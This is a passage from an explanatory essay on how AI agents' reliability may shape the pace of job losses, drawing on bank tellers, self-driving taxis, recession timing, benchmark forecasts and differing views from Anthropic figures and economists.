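Falling wages can also slow the process, because people who lose their jobs compete for the ones that remain and push pay down. If pay in the $1,000-error example fell from $50 to $40 a task, the agent would need to be more accurate to be worth using, and at the slower pace the firm would switch about seven months later.

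Losses can also partly reverse after a sudden shock. Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, simulated a market of 300 workers and 25 firms in which AI systems suddenly start applying for jobs at 70% of the human wage. Unemployment at first rose about nine percentage points above its level in a market without AI. As cheap AI led firms to expand and dismissed workers found new jobs, the gap narrowed to about three points, then widened again to between four and five. If customers bought much more when prices fell, AI had almost no lasting effect. Fofanah chose the numbers to illustrate a mechanism and held wages fixed, so the results are weak evidence of how large or long a real shock would be.

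### Bank tellers before and after the smartphone

Bank tellers kept their jobs through one wave of automation and lost many of them in the next. The first cash machines swallowed cards and paid out the wrong amounts. Once they worked well, a transaction cost a bank 27 cents by machine and $1.07 with a teller, according to *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026). Between 1988 and 2004, tellers per branch fell by more than a third, but the number of urban branches rose by more than 40%, partly because of deregulation, so the two changes roughly cancelled out. From 1970 to 2010, teller jobs rose from just under 300,000 to about 600,000, according to the Ford School's *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*.

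Then customers began to bank on their phones. The number of full-time tellers fell from 332,000 in 2010 to 164,000 in 2022, a drop Oks attributes mainly to smartphones. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* lists 339,200 teller jobs in 2025, but that figure includes part-time jobs, so it doesn't show a recovery. The bureau expects the number to fall another 13% by 2035.

Del Prete (2026), in *The Threshold Effect*, treats the decline as the result of reaching a threshold, which took banks decades. Cash machines took over withdrawals, websites took over transfers and most questions, and phones took over cheque deposits. Too little work then remained to justify the cost of the branch. This supports the idea that the conditions for job losses can build up unseen while employment holds steady.

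But the losses were not sudden. The number of full-time tellers fell by about 6% a year for 12 years, and part of that fall happened during the pandemic. A change in the law didn't cause an immediate collapse either. Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* says a 2003 act of Congress helped make phone deposits possible, but the long decline began only after 2010. Del Prete also describes a rapid collapse in medical transcription, a job with only one main task, but by his own dates the decline took well over a decade.

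Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, argues that AI is still in its "ATM phase". The comparison is limited because tellers could move to selling mortgages and keep doing that work, which cash machines never became able to do, whereas the next version of an AI agent may be able to do whatever its users have moved on to. Phone banking also spread without a machine having to do a teller's job reliably, because customers did the work themselves. A firm that gives its tax returns to an agent, by contrast, is still responsible for the result.

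A sudden loss in one occupation also might not show up in national figures. If every American teller lost their job within a year, layoffs would rise by about 28,000 a month, less than 2% of the current total. Occupations could therefore lose jobs suddenly, one after another, while national employment changed gradually.

### The long wait for self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the clearest case of a technology that worked most of the time for years before anyone could rely on it. Tawil says reliable systems took more than two decades to develop, and attributes the delay to the gap between what the cars could do and how dependably they did it. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Once the service worked in several cities, it grew quickly, from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to about 250,000 in April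 2025, according to Waymo.

Its rival Cruise shows that a firm can also lose ground after reaching the market, if one serious failure makes the regulator stricter. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

The history fits the idea of a long delay followed by rapid growth, but office work differs from driving. A safety driver has to sit in one car for the whole journey, so a supervised car saves no labour, but one office worker can check several agents, so firms can cut jobs long before agents are fit to work alone. Growth after the threshold could also be faster in offices, because a taxi company has to buy cars and prepare for each new city, while an AI supplier can give thousands of firms a new model in a day. Those firms would still have to connect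 it to their own records and procedures.

### Waiting for a recession

A recession can bunch job losses together even if the thresholds are far apart. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that nearly all the loss of routine jobs in America since the mid-1980s happened around recessions, even though the technology replacing them improved continuously. Goldman expects a delayed wave of job losses based on the same pattern.

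If agents crossed firms' reliability thresholds at a steady rate over 16 years and a recession came halfway through, firms that had put off job cuts during the first eight years could make them all within months. Half of the total job losses would then come suddenly, even though neither AI nor the thresholds had changed suddenly.

The pattern may not carry over to AI. Many routine jobs were in factories, which lose orders in recessions whether or not machines are improving, and also faced growing competition from imports. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels studied recessions in 17 developed countries and found no sign that technology slowed the recovery of employment outside the United States. Firms also seem to be adjusting to AI by hiring fewer junior workers while the economy is healthy, so they may have fewer jobs to cut when a recession comes.

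### A forecast that unreliability will last

*AI's Reliability Gap*, published in June 2026, makes the fullest case that unreliability will hold back job losses. It argues that benchmark scores rise by roughly the same amount each time developers multiply the computing power behind their models by a given factor. By its estimate, effective computing power has grown about tenfold a year since 2022, or 10,000-fold in all, yet agents still fail most realistic office tests. Developers may not be able to get the large amounts of money and electricity needed to continue growing at that pace.

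The essay also gives reasons to doubt that developers can train agents for office work as successfully as they have for maths and code, where a program can mark the answers. Two people may want different things from the same report, and a business can change its procedures faster than a developer can retrain a model.

Some of its evidence concerns failures that a higher average score might not fix. In one test, researchers removed information that the models could have obtained by asking. With full information, the models succeeded at least once in three attempts on 75% to 89% of tasks, but with information missing they did so on only 4% to 24%. In another test, an agent running Claude Fable 5 produced working code on 72.6% of tasks but secure code on only 29%, and an employer watching the programs run would not notice which were insecure.

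Models released since June have weakened the case for slow progress by setting much higher records on the Remote Labor Index and the revised Agents' Last Exam. The essay also warned that restrictions like the American government's suspension of Fable 5 might keep new models away from businesses. By October, Epoch AI was using Fable 5's successor to make some of its charts.

These gains are in average scores, though, and the essay's main claim is about reliability. GPT-6 Astra's uneven results across repeated runs of APEX-Agents show that newer models still complete more tasks at least once than they complete every time. APEX-Agents isn't one of the essay's ten benchmarks, so these results can't show whether that gap has narrowed since June.

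The essay's forecast depends heavily on how fast AI improves. It points out that no model was close to 90% on any of its ten benchmarks, and argues that the evidence is unlikely to support predictions of mass automation even in five or ten years. On the banking version of τ-bench, the best model passed about 37% of tasks. If the failure rate halves every 2.5 years, agents will reach 90% in early 2033. At the pace in OpenAI's figures, they will reach it between mid-2029 and early 2030.

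The argument from computing power is also weaker than it looks. The essay says scores follow an S-shaped curve as computing power grows. Such a curve is steepest in the middle, so more computing power should still help a lot on a test where agents score 37%. The curve flattens near the top, which supports the essay's claim that the last few percentage points will be hard to gain. That matters for firms that need 99%, but not for firms that can use an agent at 60% or 80%, with or without a reviewer.

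### Two readings from inside Anthropic

In May 2025, Dario Amodei told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* contrasts this with Goldman Sachs's forecast of a temporary rise in unemployment of about half a percentage point. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also assumes no sudden drop in employment, and its *Employment Projections* (2026) has the American economy adding 5.9 million jobs between 2025 and 2035.

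Amodei bases his case on how AI differs from earlier machines. In Tawil's summary, older technologies improved over decades and affected particular industries, so workers could move to others. AI is improving within years and threatens junior staff in many fields at once, and developers are quickly fixing its weaknesses. In terms of the calculation above, a general-purpose system would reach the thresholds for many occupations at the same time, including some that displaced workers might have moved to.

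He made his more hopeful remark, about everyone doing the remaining 10% of a job, in May 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). In June he returned to a more pessimistic view, suggesting that lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that AI had not significantly affected the American labour market. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, and it had not risen faster among workers whose jobs include many tasks that people use Claude to automate than among other workers. He attributed this to AI's uneven abilities. No occupation in the O\*NET database had all its tasks done by Claude, and complex work still needed people to direct it and catch its errors. He didn't expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment over the following year.

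Despite the headline, Lichtenberg's article doesn't show that Amodei was wrong, because McCrory's forecast runs to July 2027 and Amodei's to May 2030. Unemployment figures also leave out graduates who settle for other work, and firms can cut jobs without automating every task in them. But McCrory's data are evidence against the idea that AI is already replacing whole occupations across the economy.

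The threshold calculation shows roughly what Amodei's forecast requires. If agents failed 30% of entry-level tasks in 2025 and the failure rate halves every 2.5 years, it will be 7.5% in 2030. Half of entry-level jobs could disappear by then only if firms accept that failure rate or if one reviewer can check the work of several agents. At OpenAI's pace, the rate in 2030 would be between 1.5% and 2.6%, about the same as the worker's in the cost example. That would make his forecast much more plausible, though employers would still have to cut the jobs within months of being able to.

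### Whether agents take the easy tasks or the hard ones

Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, argue that forecasters should ask which tasks AI takes over, as well as how many. In their example, which Gans also uses, accounting clerks lost their simpler tasks to computers, and their wages rose by 39% while their employment fell by 32%. Inventory clerks lost their harder tasks, tracking and pricing. Their wages fell by 13% and their employment grew by 175%, because more people could do the job.

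The two economists found the same pattern across 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018. It implies that unreliable AI could affect jobs in opposite ways. If agents are dependable only at simple tasks, the remaining human work is harder, and fewer people can do it. If agents do the difficult analysis and staff only collect documents and talk to customers, employers can hire less-skilled people and pay them less. Wages would then change before employment fell.

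Autor and Thompson expect AI to raise the pay of senior software engineers, lower that of juniors, and perhaps bring more people into the field. So far, employers in occupations exposed to AI have hired fewer young workers, which doesn't fit with more people entering.

They also warn that work shared between people and AI may not last. For a short time, teams of people and computers beat the best computers at chess and Go, but then adding a person no longer improved the play. If the same happens in offices, reviewing AI's work will be a temporary job, and workers who moved into it will face a second job loss.

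Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults will still have jobs in 2030, and that those jobs won't be fundamentally different from today's. They are less certain about 2040 and 2050. Most adults could still be working with unemployment at 15%, so their forecast for 2030 doesn't rule out large job losses. It does suggest they expect no general collapse in the value of human skill by then.

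### Slow first, then fast

Tawil's survey for the Carnegie Endowment describes two camps besides "the patient". "The alarmed" expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar labour over roughly the next decade, and "the excited" expect AI to create more work than it destroys. The excited can point to a study of Finnish firms, which increased employment by 23% after adopting industrial automation because they used the machines to make new products.

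People alarmed about job losses reply that new businesses may not need many workers. In one experiment, start-ups randomly assigned to training in uses of AI earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others. If such firms undercut older ones, as *Organizing Intelligence* predicts, an established company's staff could lose their jobs before agents meet the company's own reliability threshold.

Tawil points out that both camps could be right, one after the other. Adoption may be slow for years, then speed up abruptly when a breakthrough removes the main obstacle. That breakthrough might be an improvement in agents' ability to recognise their own errors. Firms could then stop checking the work agents are confident about in many kinds of task at once, including tasks where their average success rate is still far too low to leave all their work unchecked. This ability has improved much less than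 average scores, so a sudden gain in it would be a stronger warning of rapid job losses than another record benchmark score.
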